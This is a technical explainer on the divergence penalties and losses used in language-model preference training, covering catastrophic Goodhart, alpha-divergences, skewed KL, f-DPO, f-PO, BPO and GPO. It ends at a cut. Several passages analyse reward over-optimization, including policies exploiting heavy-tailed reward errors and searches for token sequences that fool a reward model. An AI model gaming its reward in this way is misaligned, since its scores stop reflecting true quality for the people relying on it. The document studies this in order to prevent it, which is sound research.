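Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small reverse KL. A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

Their construction scales up the probabilities of all responses with rewards above a threshold t until they total c/t, for a constant c. The average reward then rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is about (c/t) · log(c/(t · P(r > t))), which goes to zero as t grows because the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

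Suppose that P(r > t) = t⁻³ and c = 1. With t = 1,000, the policy moves 0.1% of its probability to responses with reward above t, which raises average reward by 1.5 and requires a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the same increase requires 0.00003 nats. If P(r > t) = e^(−t) instead, raising average reward by 1 requires about 1 nat however large t is.

If the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, the true quality of such low-KL policies approaches a value no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit.

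When f′ has a finite limit at infinity, moving probability m onto rare responses adds at most a fixed multiple of m to the divergence. The construction's divergence is then proportional to c/t, which can be made arbitrarily small for any reward without an upper bound, even a Gaussian one. Forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and total variation therefore fail to limit the gain even for light-tailed rewards where reverse KL succeeds. Chi-squared, however, limits the gain whenever the reward has finite variance under the reference policy, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality above. In the t⁻³ example, the construction has a χ² of about 1,000 at t = 1,000 and about a million at t = 1,000,000.

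*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, a 2026 reply by Zhang, Li and colleagues, proposes Rényi divergences of order above 1. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), so limiting it is the same as limiting chi-squared. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the reward gain finite if P(|r| > t) falls at least as fast as an exponential of some positive power of t. This condition covers many heavy tails but excludes power laws such as t⁻³, which the variance bound does cover. The paper's bound also contains constants that remain as the limit shrinks to zero, so it shows that the gain is finite but not that a small limit means a small gain.

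They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. To create heavy-tailed rewards, they raised the size of each training reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy drifted. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. The pattern was the same when the heavy tails came from a second policy's search for token sequences that fool a reward model, without any transformation of the rewards.

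Part of this advantage may come from a stronger penalty. Every run used β = 1, and near the reference policy a Rényi penalty of order k is k times as strong as reverse KL, so the order-10 penalty was ten times as strong there.

### Exact optima and trained policies

These comparisons all describe exact optima at a given β, and a larger β can make up for a weak limit at infinity. With forward KL, if β equals the full width of the reward range, no response can have an advantage above β, so very rare responses stay rare. But the policy is also more cautious. In the earlier 50/50 example, where the reward gap equals β, the better response gets only 71% of the probability.

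Training also rarely finds the responses that are a problem in theory. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model overrates. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model that served as the reference. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and add 13.35 nats of reverse KL. The same change would add only 0.01 nats of forward KL, so at β = 1 the reward gain would exceed the penalty. But a policy that learns from its own samples would essentially never generate that sequence, so it would never learn to use it.

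The same researchers found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. Rewards were approximately normal on 16,000 responses sampled from the chat model, although the result for random token sequences was ambiguous. They instead attribute the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured to a dependence between reward errors and true quality, which can lower quality even when the errors are light-tailed.

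In the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, where a larger reward model served as the true reward, the choice between chi-squared and reverse KL mattered far less than having a penalty at all. With the best β for each, the median true reward was 16.94 under chi-squared and 16.81 under reverse KL, with standard deviations across five runs of 0.07 and 0.27. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty scored 9.16.

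## Alpha-divergences and skewed KL

The alpha-divergences are a family with a single parameter, α, that includes chi-squared, reverse KL and forward KL, although these three treat rare and low-reward responses very differently. Varying α changes the shape of the penalty, while β changes its size. Skewed KL is a separate modification that uses a mixing weight to limit how large a KL divergence can become.

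### The generator and its numbering

Wang and colleagues define the α-divergence by the generator

f(u) = (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α) / (α(α − 1)),

whose derivative is

f′(u) = (1 − u^(−α))/α.

At α = 1 the derivative is 1 − 1/u, the slope of forward KL. At α = 0 the formula gives 0/0, but for small α, u^(−α) is close to 1 − α log u, so the derivative tends to log u, the slope of reverse KL. At α = ½ the generator becomes 2(√u − 1)², which gives twice the squared Hellinger distance and is symmetric in the two policies. Every member of the family has f′(1) = 0 and f″(1) = 1, so equal values of β give equal penalties near the reference policy without rescaling.

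Many other papers put the exponent α, rather than 1 − α, on the ratio. This swaps the two ends, so α = 1 means reverse KL. Han and colleagues use the same generator as Wang and colleagues but swap the KL names, so their "reverse KL" is the limit at α = 1. They got their best results with α = 0.1, but they use the divergence as a measure of fit, so this doesn't show which α is best for a penalty.

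### From an exponential tail to a power law

Setting f′(u) equal to (r − λ)/β and solving for u gives the optimal ratio:

u = (1 − α(r − λ)/β)^(−1/α).

Here λ is the reward at which the ratio u equals 1. As α approaches zero, the formula becomes exp((r − λ)/β), the exponential tilt from which DPO is derived. For positive α, a response whose reward is dβ below λ has ratio (1 + αd)^(−1/α), which falls as a power of d when d is large. Doubling a large d divides this ratio by about 4 at α = ½ and by about 2 at α = 1. Under reverse KL, doubling d squares the ratio, so 0.01 becomes 0.0001.

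The table shows the optimal ratio for three rewards, measured from break-even.

| α | Reward 10β below | Reward 1.5β below | Reward 0.8β above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (chi-squared) | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| −½ | 0 | 0.06 | 1.96 |
| 0 (reverse KL) | 0.00005 | 0.22 | 2.23 |
| ½ | 0.03 | 0.33 | 2.78 |
| 1 (forward KL) | 0.09 | 0.40 | 5.00 |

Raising α increases the ratio in every column, so bad responses keep more of their probability and good ones gain more. No value of α can do the first without the second. For positive α, the ratio becomes infinite at a reward β/α above break-even, so λ is always high enough to keep the best reward below that point.

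In the earlier example with three responses (reference probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1; rewards 0, 1.2 and 2; β = 1), α = ½ gives probabilities of 0.210, 0.450 and 0.340. Each lies between the reverse KL and forward KL values.

### Negative α and exact zeros

For negative α, the slope at u = 0 is finite, at −1/|α|. The optimal policy therefore gives zero probability to any response whose reward is at least β/|α| below break-even. Above that cutoff the ratio is

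u = (1 + |α|(r − λ)/β)^(1/|α|).

At α = −1 the generator is ½(u − 1)², or chi-squared, and the ratio is a straight line in the reward.

Every negative α therefore fails the conditions of f-DPO's Theorem 1, as chi-squared does. Huang and colleagues fix this at α = −1 by adding reverse KL to the penalty, which would also work for other negative α.

### The link to Tsallis entropy

Reinforcement-learning researchers arrived at exact zeros by another route. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. If the bonus is the ordinary Shannon entropy, the optimal policy is a softmax, which gives some probability to every action, however bad. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) replaced that bonus with the policy's average of ½(1 − π(a)). The optimal policy then becomes a "sparsemax", which *q-Munchausen Reinforcement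 Learning* (2022) writes as

π(a) = max(Q(a)/τ − ψ, 0),

where Q(a) is the long-run reward expected from action a, τ is the coefficient of the bonus, and ψ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) notes that the sparse policy can outperform the softmax one, more clearly so as the number of actions grows.

The new bonus is a special case of Tsallis entropy,

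S_q(π) = k(1 − Σ π(a)^q)/(q − 1),

with q = 2 and k = ½. Shannon entropy is the limit at q = 1 with k = 1. To connect this to the α-divergence, suppose that the reference policy is uniform over N responses, so that u = Nπ. Substituting this into the generator shows that a penalty of β times the α-divergence equals, up to a constant, a Tsallis bonus with

q = 1 − α and coefficient βN^(q−1)/(qk).

Reverse KL thus corresponds to Shannon entropy, and chi-squared to the sparsemax case. A uniform reference makes little sense for language because almost all strings of tokens are gibberish. Preference training therefore needs a fluent reference policy. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) similarly moves from an entropy to a divergence between policies. In its standard definition, the Tsallis KL divergence of order q is q times the α-divergence with α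 = 1 − q.

Advice about q does not transfer directly to α, because the coefficient N^(q−1)/(qk) changes with q. In the Tsallis literature, a larger q weakens the regularization, which vanishes at q = ∞ (*Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning*, 2022). With f-DPO's generator, the corresponding limit is very negative α, which penalizes any ratio above 1 so heavily that the optimal policy returns to the reference policy. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review, lists the ability to tune a policy's commitment through q alone as a benefit of Tsallis methods, but part of that effect is a change in the size of the penalty.

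An ordinary language model also cannot give a response exactly zero probability, because its softmax outputs are always positive. Training under a negative α could only push the probabilities of dropped responses towards zero.

### Skewed KL and its bound

Skewed KL replaces the second distribution in a KL divergence with a mixture of both. With a mixing weight w between 0 and 1, its two forms are

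skewed reverse KL = KL(π ‖ (1 − w)π_ref + wπ),

skewed forward KL = KL(π_ref ‖ (1 − w)π + wπ_ref).

Setting w = 0 recovers the ordinary divergences. Papers on skewed KL usually call the mixing weight α, but it is unrelated to the α above.

Skewed reverse KL is bounded because its mixture is at least wπ for every response, so the ratio of π to the mixture never exceeds 1/w. The average of the ratio's logarithm is therefore at most log(1/w), which is 2.30 nats for w = 0.1 and 4.61 nats for w = 0.01. The same argument works for skewed forward KL. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the convexity of KL to show that the skewed divergence is also at most (1 − w) times the ordinary one.

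As a penalty, skewed reverse KL has the generator u log(u/(1 − w + wu)), with slope

f′(u) = log(u/(1 − w + wu)) + (1 − w)/(1 − w + wu).

*Distilling What Matters* (2026) derives the same expression, in different notation, as part of a training gradient. The slope approaches log(1/w) as u grows, but it still falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. Skewed forward KL has the generator −log(w + (1 − w)u) and slope −(1 − w)/(w + (1 − w)u), which is finite in both limits. Both generators have f″(1) = (1 − w)², so at w = 0.1 and equal β they penalize small changes 19% less than reverse KL. The table lists both generators shifted and scaled so that f′(1) = 0 and f″(1) = 1.

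| Penalty | f′ as u → 0 | f′ as u → ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −∞ | ∞ |
| Skewed reverse KL, w = 0.1 | −∞ | 1.73 |
| Forward KL | −∞ | 1 |
| Skewed forward KL, w = 0.1 | −10 | 1.11 |

Skewing reverse KL removes the growing slope that heavily penalizes very rare responses, so the policy can concentrate on a rare response with an inflated reward, much as it can under Jensen-Shannon. Skewing forward KL lets the optimal policy assign zero probability to any response whose reward is at least 10β below break-even. Only the skewed reverse form meets the conditions of Theorem 1 and could be used directly in an f-DPO loss.

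For text, the bound also depends on whether the mixture combines distributions over whole responses or over next tokens. Skewing the whole-response distribution caps the total divergence at log(1/w), however long the response. Skewing each next-token distribution caps each token's divergence at log(1/w), so 200 tokens at w = 0.1 could add up to 460 nats. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* also shows that under whole-response skewing, the divergence at each new token tends to zero once the preceding text is much more likely under the trained model than under the other one, so the penalty weakens where the drift is largest.

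### Skewed KL in distillation

Skewed KL entered language-model training through distillation, in which a small student model is trained to match the output probabilities of a larger teacher. *DistiLLM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used it as the training loss, mainly to keep gradients stable, and credited the definition to a 2001 paper by Lee. The gradient of ordinary forward KL contains the teacher's probability divided by the student's, which becomes very large when an output is likely under the teacher but has almost no probability under the student. With w = 0.1, the corresponding factor in skewed KL cannot exceed 9. A larger w also makes the divergence easier to estimate from few samples, but it shrinks the gradient. In the paper's tests, w = 0.1 worked best.

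They distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model into a 0.1-billion-parameter one and scored its answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. On the Dolly test set, skewing raised the score from 23.5 to 24.8 for forward KL and from 23.8 to 25.2 for reverse KL. The largest gain for each divergence was 5.6 points, on Super-Natural Instructions for forward KL and Unnatural Instructions for reverse KL.

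*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) later compared the same pair of model sizes, and its results support only half of this result. It reports that skewing raised forward KL's average score over five test sets from 16.66 to 19.37, but reverse KL's only from 19.34 to 19.48, with skewed reverse KL scoring lower than plain reverse KL on three of the five sets. The benefit for forward KL looks solid, but the benefit for reverse KL seems to depend on the training set-up.

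Later methods combine the two forms. *DistiLLM-2* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies skewed forward KL to answers written by the teacher and skewed reverse KL to answers written by the student, and adjusts the mixing weight for each example. In an ablation across three student models, the adjustment raised the average win rate from 43.6% to 45.2%. The best fixed weight varied with the models and the stage of training. In the second epoch, 0.01 beat 0.1 for a student of Mistral-7B, while 0.1 was better for a student of Qwen2. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) similarly applies skewed forward KL to the teacher's partial solutions and skewed reverse KL to the student's.

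All of these methods use skewed KL to fit a target. *SelecTKD* (2025) proves that for any w below 1, the skewed divergences, like the ordinary ones, are minimized when the student is identical to the teacher. In a penalty, w would change the optimal policy, so a weight that speeds up distillation may not work well for preference training.

No study appears to have used skewed KL as the reference-policy penalty in preference optimization. The DistiLLM paper leaves preference optimization to future work. The DistiLLM-2 loss, like DPO's, raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of another, but its log ratios compare the student with the teacher. DistiLLM-2 also tested DPO on distilled students. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, replacing ordinary fine-tuning with distillation before DPO raised the average win rate from 30% to 60%. That gain comes from a better starting model,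 because the penalty during DPO was still reverse KL.

### What α adds to β

Tuning β alone can improve results considerably. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found, for DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models, that weakening the penalty generally improved results on AlpacaEval 2 up to a point. A second parameter is worth tuning only if it produces policies that tuning β cannot.

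Write x for (r − λ)/β. For small x, the optimal ratio is

u ≈ 1 + x + ½(1 + α)x².

β determines x and so acts on every term, while α first appears in the squared term. It therefore matters only when rewards differ from break-even by an appreciable fraction of β. With just two possible responses it adds nothing at all, because β alone can produce every policy between the reference and one that always gives the better answer.

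The difference appears with three responses. The next table uses the earlier example, with β set for each α so that the average reward is 1.25 in every row.

| α | β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1.2) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (chi-squared) | 0.90 | 0.122 | 0.631 | 0.247 |
| 0 (reverse KL) | 0.89 | 0.168 | 0.516 | 0.316 |
| ½ | 0.94 | 0.198 | 0.441 | 0.361 |
| 1 (forward KL) | 1.00 | 0.222 | 0.380 | 0.398 |

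The four policies earn the same reward in different ways. The forward KL policy gives the worst answer 22% of the time and the best answer 40% of the time, while the chi-squared policy mostly gives the middling answer. Which policy is better depends on how much harm a bad answer does and how far the highest rewards can be trusted.

The choice of α matters most for very rare responses. To reach a probability of one half, as in the earlier calculation, a one-in-a-million response needs a reward advantage of 13.8β at α = 0, 8.0β at α = 0.1 and 28β at α = −0.1. A response with reference probability e^(−200) needs 200β at α = 0 but only 10.7β at α = 0.1. A small positive α therefore removes most of the protection against extremely unlikely responses while barely changing the treatment of common ones.

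Both α and β affect which responses the policy drops. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* shows that q and the temperature are interchangeable for controlling which actions get zero probability. In the formula for negative α, the cutoff β/|α| depends only on the quotient, so α = −1 with β = 1 and α = −½ with β = ½ both put it 1 below break-even. The surviving responses still get different ratios. For example, a response whose reward is 1 above break-even has a ratio of 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

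Training may not respond to α as smoothly as these formulas do. In a toy model of distillation, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that interpolating between forward and reverse KL changed the student's entropy gradually early in training but abruptly at convergence. That experiment varied the divergence used to fit the student to the teacher, not a penalty. Under an α-divergence penalty, the optimal policy changes continuously with α, so a sudden jump between neighbouring values of α would have to come from the training process.

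## Direct preference losses built from f-divergences

Under the conditions of Theorem 1, the density ratio determines the reward up to a constant, so each admissible penalty yields an f-DPO loss for training directly on preference pairs. f-PO instead uses the generator to measure how well the policy fits a fixed target, so the generator affects training differently.

### The f-DPO loss and its special cases

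Let u_w and u_l be the density ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. The f-DPO loss is

L = −E log σ(m), with m = β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l).

The margin m is the reward gap that the policy implies, and σ(m) is the implied probability that the preferred response wins. Training starts with both ratios at 1, so m = 0 and the loss is log 2 under every penalty.

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues first fine-tunes the model on the preference dataset by supervised learning. It then repeatedly samples a batch of pairs, computes the loss with the chosen f, and updates the model by gradient descent. As in DPO, the loss needs only the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference policy.

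The table gives the margin for each penalty, using the generators from the f-DPO paper. The last three columns show the weight β u f″(u), explained below, for β = 1.

| Penalty | Margin m | Weight β u f″(u) | u = ¼ | u = 1 | u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | β(log u_w − log u_l) | β | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | β log(u_w/(1 + u_w)) − β log(u_l/(1 + u_l)) | β/(1 + u) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
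| α-divergence, α = ½ | 2β(u_l^(−½) − u_w^(−½)) | β u^(−½) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Forward KL | β(1/u_l − 1/u_w) | β/u | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

For a general α between 0 and 1, the margin is (β/α)(u_l^(−α) − u_w^(−α)) and the weight is β u^(−α).

### How strongly the loss pushes each response

The weight comes from the chain rule. A small change in log π(y) changes log u by the same amount, because the reference policy is fixed. It changes u by u times that amount, and therefore changes β f′(u) by β u f″(u) times that amount. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

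∇L = −σ(−m) · [ β u_w f″(u_w) ∇log π(y_w) − β u_l f″(u_l) ∇log π(y_l) ].

The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the policy gives to the wrong outcome. It scales the gradient terms for both responses and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. The weights determine how the update is split between raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one.

Under reverse KL the two weights are always equal. Under the other three penalties in the table, a response's weight falls as its ratio rises. Suppose training has raised the preferred response to four times its reference probability and cut the rejected one to a quarter. Forward KL then pushes the rejected response down 16 times as hard as it pushes the preferred one up. For Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergence with α = ½, the factor is 4. The mixed penalty of Huang and colleagues has weight β(1 + u)/2, which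 increases with the ratio u, so it pushes hardest on responses whose probability has already risen relative to the reference.

The weight also equals β divided by the previously derived sensitivity to reward errors, so the loss is nearly flat where a small change in reward would greatly change the optimal policy.

A flat slope at large ratios also limits how much the policy can fit by raising the probability of preferred responses. The next table uses β = 0.1. In the middle column, the rejected response stays at its reference probability while the preferred one rises without limit. In the last column, the preferred response stays at its reference probability, and the entry is how far the rejected one must fall for the implied win probability to reach 73% (a reward gap of 1).

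| Penalty | Highest win probability from raising y_w alone | Ratio u_l needed for 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 100% | 1/22,000 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 51.7% | 1/44,000 |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | 55.0% | 1/36 |
| Forward KL | 52.5% | 1/11 |

Under the last three penalties, almost all of the fitting has to come from lowering the probability of rejected responses. *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's TRL training library, notes that ordinary DPO already widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses mostly by suppressing the rejected ones. These penalties build that tendency into the loss. The loss for a pair has little influence on whether the probability removed from the rejected response goes to the preferred response or to text that appears in no comparison.

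As the rejected response becomes less likely, the gradient on its log-probability fades sooner under forward KL than under Jensen-Shannon. With β = 0.1 and the preferred response at its reference probability, the forward KL gradient has magnitude 0.05 when the rejected response is also at its reference probability. It peaks at about 0.30 when the rejected response falls to 1/13 of its reference probability, and drops to 0.0005 at 1/100, where σ(−m) is nearly zero. The reverse KL gradient also starts at 0.05, but it is still 0.039 at 1/100 and 0.020 at one millionth. The Jensen-Shannon weight can at most double from its starting value, so the Jensen-Shannon gradient also fades slowly.

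Forward KL reduces a rejected response's probability to a few percent of its value under the reference policy, then lowers it little further. At the same β, this keeps the policy much closer to the reference than reverse KL does.

Forward KL also pushes hard to raise a preferred response whose probability training has accidentally lowered. At β = 0.1, with u_w = 1/20 and u_l = 1, the push is 1.7, versus 0.06 under reverse KL. Such large gradients can make training unstable. At the same β, a log ratio of −10, which is a small change per token in a long response, gives a weight of 2,200.

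These weights matter even though Theorem 1 concerns only the optimum. Most preference datasets label each pair once, so widening the margin on a pair always lowers its loss. In practice, the trained policy therefore depends on when training stops and how the margins grew until then.

### f-PO: fitting a fixed target

Han and colleagues keep the optimal policy of DPO, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), as the target and use an f-divergence to measure the distance to it. They first rewrite both policies so that β no longer divides the reward:

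π̂(y) ∝ π(y)^β π_ref(y)^(1−β) and π̂*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)).

The blended distributions π̂ and π̂* are equal exactly when π = π*, so minimizing D_f(π̂, π̂*) over all policies gives π* for any f. At β = 0.1, the reference policy has nine-tenths of the weight in π̂ on the log scale, so descriptions such as "mode-seeking" apply to that blend and only indirectly to the model that generates text.

Han and colleagues avoid computing the two normalizing constants by drawing K responses from the reference policy and normalizing over only those. With g_i = β log u_i, the policy's normalized probability for response i is e^(g_i)/Σ_j e^(g_j), and the target's is e^(r_i)/Σ_j e^(r_j). The loss is the f-divergence between these two lists of K probabilities. Their Theorem 2 shows that this loss approaches the full divergence as K grows.

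With K = 2, the policy's share of the first response is p = σ(g₁ − g₂), and g₁ − g₂ is the DPO margin. The target's share is σ(r₁ − r₂), the Bradley-Terry win probability. Preference datasets usually contain no rewards, so Han and colleagues replace the target shares with 1 − ε for the preferred response and ε for the rejected one. This label smoothing gives the pairwise loss

(1 − ε) f(p/(1 − ε)) + ε f((1 − p)/ε).

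With f(u) = −log u and ε tending to zero, this loss becomes −log p, which is DPO. With f(u) = u log u, it becomes

p log(p/(1 − ε)) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/ε),

which is the pairwise loss of EXO, a method that Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024. Here ε must be positive, because the last term becomes infinite without it. Han and colleagues use ε = 0.001 in their experiments on preference pairs.

Changing f in this loss only reweights pairs relative to one another. The gradient for each pair is always a scalar k(m) times β(∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)), so the two responses' gradients keep equal and opposite weights whatever f is. The scalar k is 1 − p for DPO and p(1 − p)(log((1 − ε)/ε) − m) for EXO.

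At m = 0, these values are 0.5 for DPO and 1.7 for EXO. At m = −10, where the policy strongly favours the response labelled as worse, DPO's value is at its maximum of 1, while EXO's is 0.0008. EXO therefore hardly corrects a policy that strongly disagrees with a label, which protects the policy from mislabelled pairs but also leaves confident mistakes in place.

### Why DPO is both "reverse KL" and mass-covering

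DPO can be correctly described as either a reverse-KL or a forward-KL method, because its penalty is reverse KL and it fits the recorded labels by minimizing forward KL, the mass-covering divergence.

Suppose annotators split 70/30 on a pair of responses. The average DPO loss is 0.61 if the policy implies the same split, and 2.76 if it implies a 99.99% preference for the majority choice. The loss therefore keeps the policy from ruling out the minority choice, which is what mass-covering means here. But with a small β, a policy that matches the split can still put most of its probability on a few responses.

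f-DPO with a forward KL penalty has a new target but still fits it with the logistic loss, while EXO keeps DPO's target and changes the fit.

### BPO's objection to the pairwise loss

f-PO promises that every f leads to the same optimal policy. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, object that the promise fails for the loss people would actually use. The full version needs a learned reward model and an estimate of the normalizing constants, while the simplified version for preference pairs aims at a different optimum.

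The objection is right about the simplified loss, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability q, and the dataset records each choice as a separate label. The win probability p that minimizes the average EXO loss satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = (2q − 1) log((1 − ε)/ε),

whereas the optimal policy has p = q. The table shows the resulting p for three values of q, with ε = 0.001.

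| Generator of the fit | q = 60% | q = 70% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log u (DPO) | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66% | 81% | 99.3% |
| u log u (EXO) | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

The EXO loss exaggerates every majority preference. When two responses have nearly equal rewards, it multiplies the reward gap by about 3.5, which is equivalent to dividing β by 3.5. Retuning β can't fully undo this, because the distortion depends on the size of the gap: true gaps of 1, 2 and 3 become 3.2, 5.3 and 6.3. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 1, no policy can match all three distorted gaps, since 3.2 + 3.2 is not 5.3. The policy that minimizes the loss then depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

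The α-divergence with α = 0.1, which did best in Han and colleagues' smaller experiments, is within one percentage point of EXO in this table. Their later benchmark runs on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used α between 0.925 and 0.99, close to DPO's −log u. At α = 0.925 and ε = 0.001, a true 70% becomes about 71%, so there is almost no distortion.

Those benchmark runs depart from the theory in another way. They replace the margin with

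(β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ,

where |y| is the length of a response and γ is a constant. This formula, borrowed from a method called SimPO, contains no reference policy, so the guarantee about π* does not apply to it at all.

Kim and colleagues' other complaint, about estimating normalizing constants, is too strong. If the target share in a pair is the true Bradley-Terry probability, each pair's divergence is zero exactly when p equals that probability. The optimal policy achieves this for every pair, and if the pairs cover all responses, no other policy does. Two samples are therefore enough to preserve the optimum when the rewards are known. The hard labels cause the distortion, and f-PO with a reward model avoids them. Han and colleagues tested that version with K = 4.

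### Matching ratios instead

Bregman preference optimization (BPO), Kim and colleagues' alternative, keeps DPO's optimum without a reward model. It works with odds. Let R = e^(−m) be the odds, implied by the policy, that the rejected response should have won, and let R_data be the true odds among annotators. If R = R_data for every pair, then

π(y_w)/π(y_l) = (π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) · (1/R_data)^(1/β).

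These ratios determine the whole policy, because its probabilities sum to one.

BPO measures the gap between R and R_data with a Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex function h, this is the distance at R_data between h and its tangent line at R:

h(R_data) − h(R) − h′(R)(R_data − R).

It is zero only when the two odds are equal. Computing it seems to require the unknown R_data. But R_data is the probability of the opposite label divided by the probability of the recorded one, so averaging h′(R) R_data over recorded labels is the same as averaging h′(R) over opposite labels. Swapping the names of the two responses turns an opposite label into a recorded one and R into 1/R. The loss, up to a constant, is then

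h′(R) R − h(R) − h′(1/R),

and it needs only the policy, the reference policy and the labelled pairs. One choice of h gives log(1 + R), which is DPO. The table lists three others, with their pushes on the margin.

| Choice of h | Loss | Push on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (DPO) | log(1 + R) | 1/(1 + e^m) |
| KLIEP | R + log R | 1 + e^(−m) |
| LSIF | R² − 2/R | 2e^m + 2e^(−2m) |
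| Scaled Basu's power | R^(λ+1)/(s(λ + 1)) − R^(−λ)/(sλ) | (e^(λm) + e^(−(λ+1)m))/s |

KLIEP and LSIF are older methods for estimating ratios of probabilities. Kim and colleagues proposed scaled Basu's power divergence. Its parameter λ controls how much weight confident pairs get, and setting s = 4 makes the first update as large as DPO's.

The guarantee holds if every comparison can go either way, the data reflect the true odds, and the policy has unlimited capacity. With one label per pair, the DPO loss log(1 + R) falls towards zero as m grows, but the KLIEP loss R + log R and the LSIF loss R² − 2/R fall without limit. The magnitude of the gradient with respect to m never drops below 1 for KLIEP, and at m = 5 it is about 300 for LSIF, compared with 0.007 for DPO. The scaled Basu loss is also unbounded below for every λ ≥ 0. At λ = −½ and s = 4, it equals e^(−m/2), which is bounded below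 and, as Kim and colleagues observe, behaves much like DPO.

BPO therefore restores the optimum that the pairwise f-PO loss distorts, but for many choices of h it loses DPO's natural stopping point. Kim and colleagues consider the extra weight on confident pairs useful. Their reported gains over DPO may come from that weighting, since DPO has the same guaranteed optimum.

Their comparison table also marks f-DPO as failing to preserve the optimal policy, which is true only if the target is DPO's optimal policy. f-DPO deliberately targets a different policy, and its logistic loss recovers that policy under the same kind of assumptions. The two changes can be combined by computing R from the f-DPO margin, which gives a loss with any admissible f for the penalty and any suitable h for the fit.

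### Support in the TRL library

TRL offers these penalties for DPO through a setting called `f_divergence_type`. The documentation for its development version, published when the stable release was 1.10.0, lists four values: reverse KL (the default), forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergence. The coefficient α defaults to 0.5 and follows f-DPO's convention, in which α = 1 is forward KL. Total variation and chi-squared are not among the options. The default β is 0.1.

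A separate setting, `loss_type`, selects the loss used to fit the preferences. Its options include the ordinary DPO loss and EXO's pairwise loss, for which Hugging Face requires a positive ε and recommends 0.001. The library allows a non-default penalty with any loss built on the difference between the two responses' implied rewards and rejects it with other losses, so users can combine EXO's loss with a forward KL penalty. The options don't include the general f-PO loss or BPO.

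## Regularization hidden in offline preference losses

DPO and related methods are offline, meaning they train on a fixed set of comparisons without sampling from the model. Tang and colleagues determined which part of an offline loss keeps the policy near the reference and how closely its effect resembles that of a reverse KL penalty.

### One family of losses

Let ρ = log u_w − log u_l, so that the DPO margin is m = βρ. Generalized preference optimization (GPO) averages a classification loss g(βρ) over the pairs, where Tang and colleagues write f for g. GPO includes the losses behind DPO, IPO and SLiC, and Tang and colleagues propose three more that no preference method had used.

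| Loss | g(m) | g″(0)/∣g′(0)∣ | Best m, 60% agree | Best m, 90% agree | Best m, all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | ½ | 0.41 | 2.20 | ∞ |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 | 0.20 | 1.10 | ∞ |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 or more |
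| Savage | 1/(1 + e^m)² | ½ | 0.41 | 2.20 | ∞ |

The last three columns give the margin that minimizes the average loss on one pair in isolation when the stated share of annotators prefers the same answer. The Savage loss is concave for margins below −0.69, although Tang and colleagues present all six losses as convex.

The policy that minimizes a generalized preference optimization (GPO) loss is provably also the optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty, for the reward that minimizes the same classification loss. This guarantee is limited because each loss produces its own reward. The logistic loss recovers the Bradley-Terry scores up to a constant. Under the squared loss, a response's reward depends on how often it beats a random response from the dataset, so a different dataset gives a different reward.

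### Expanding the loss around the reference policy

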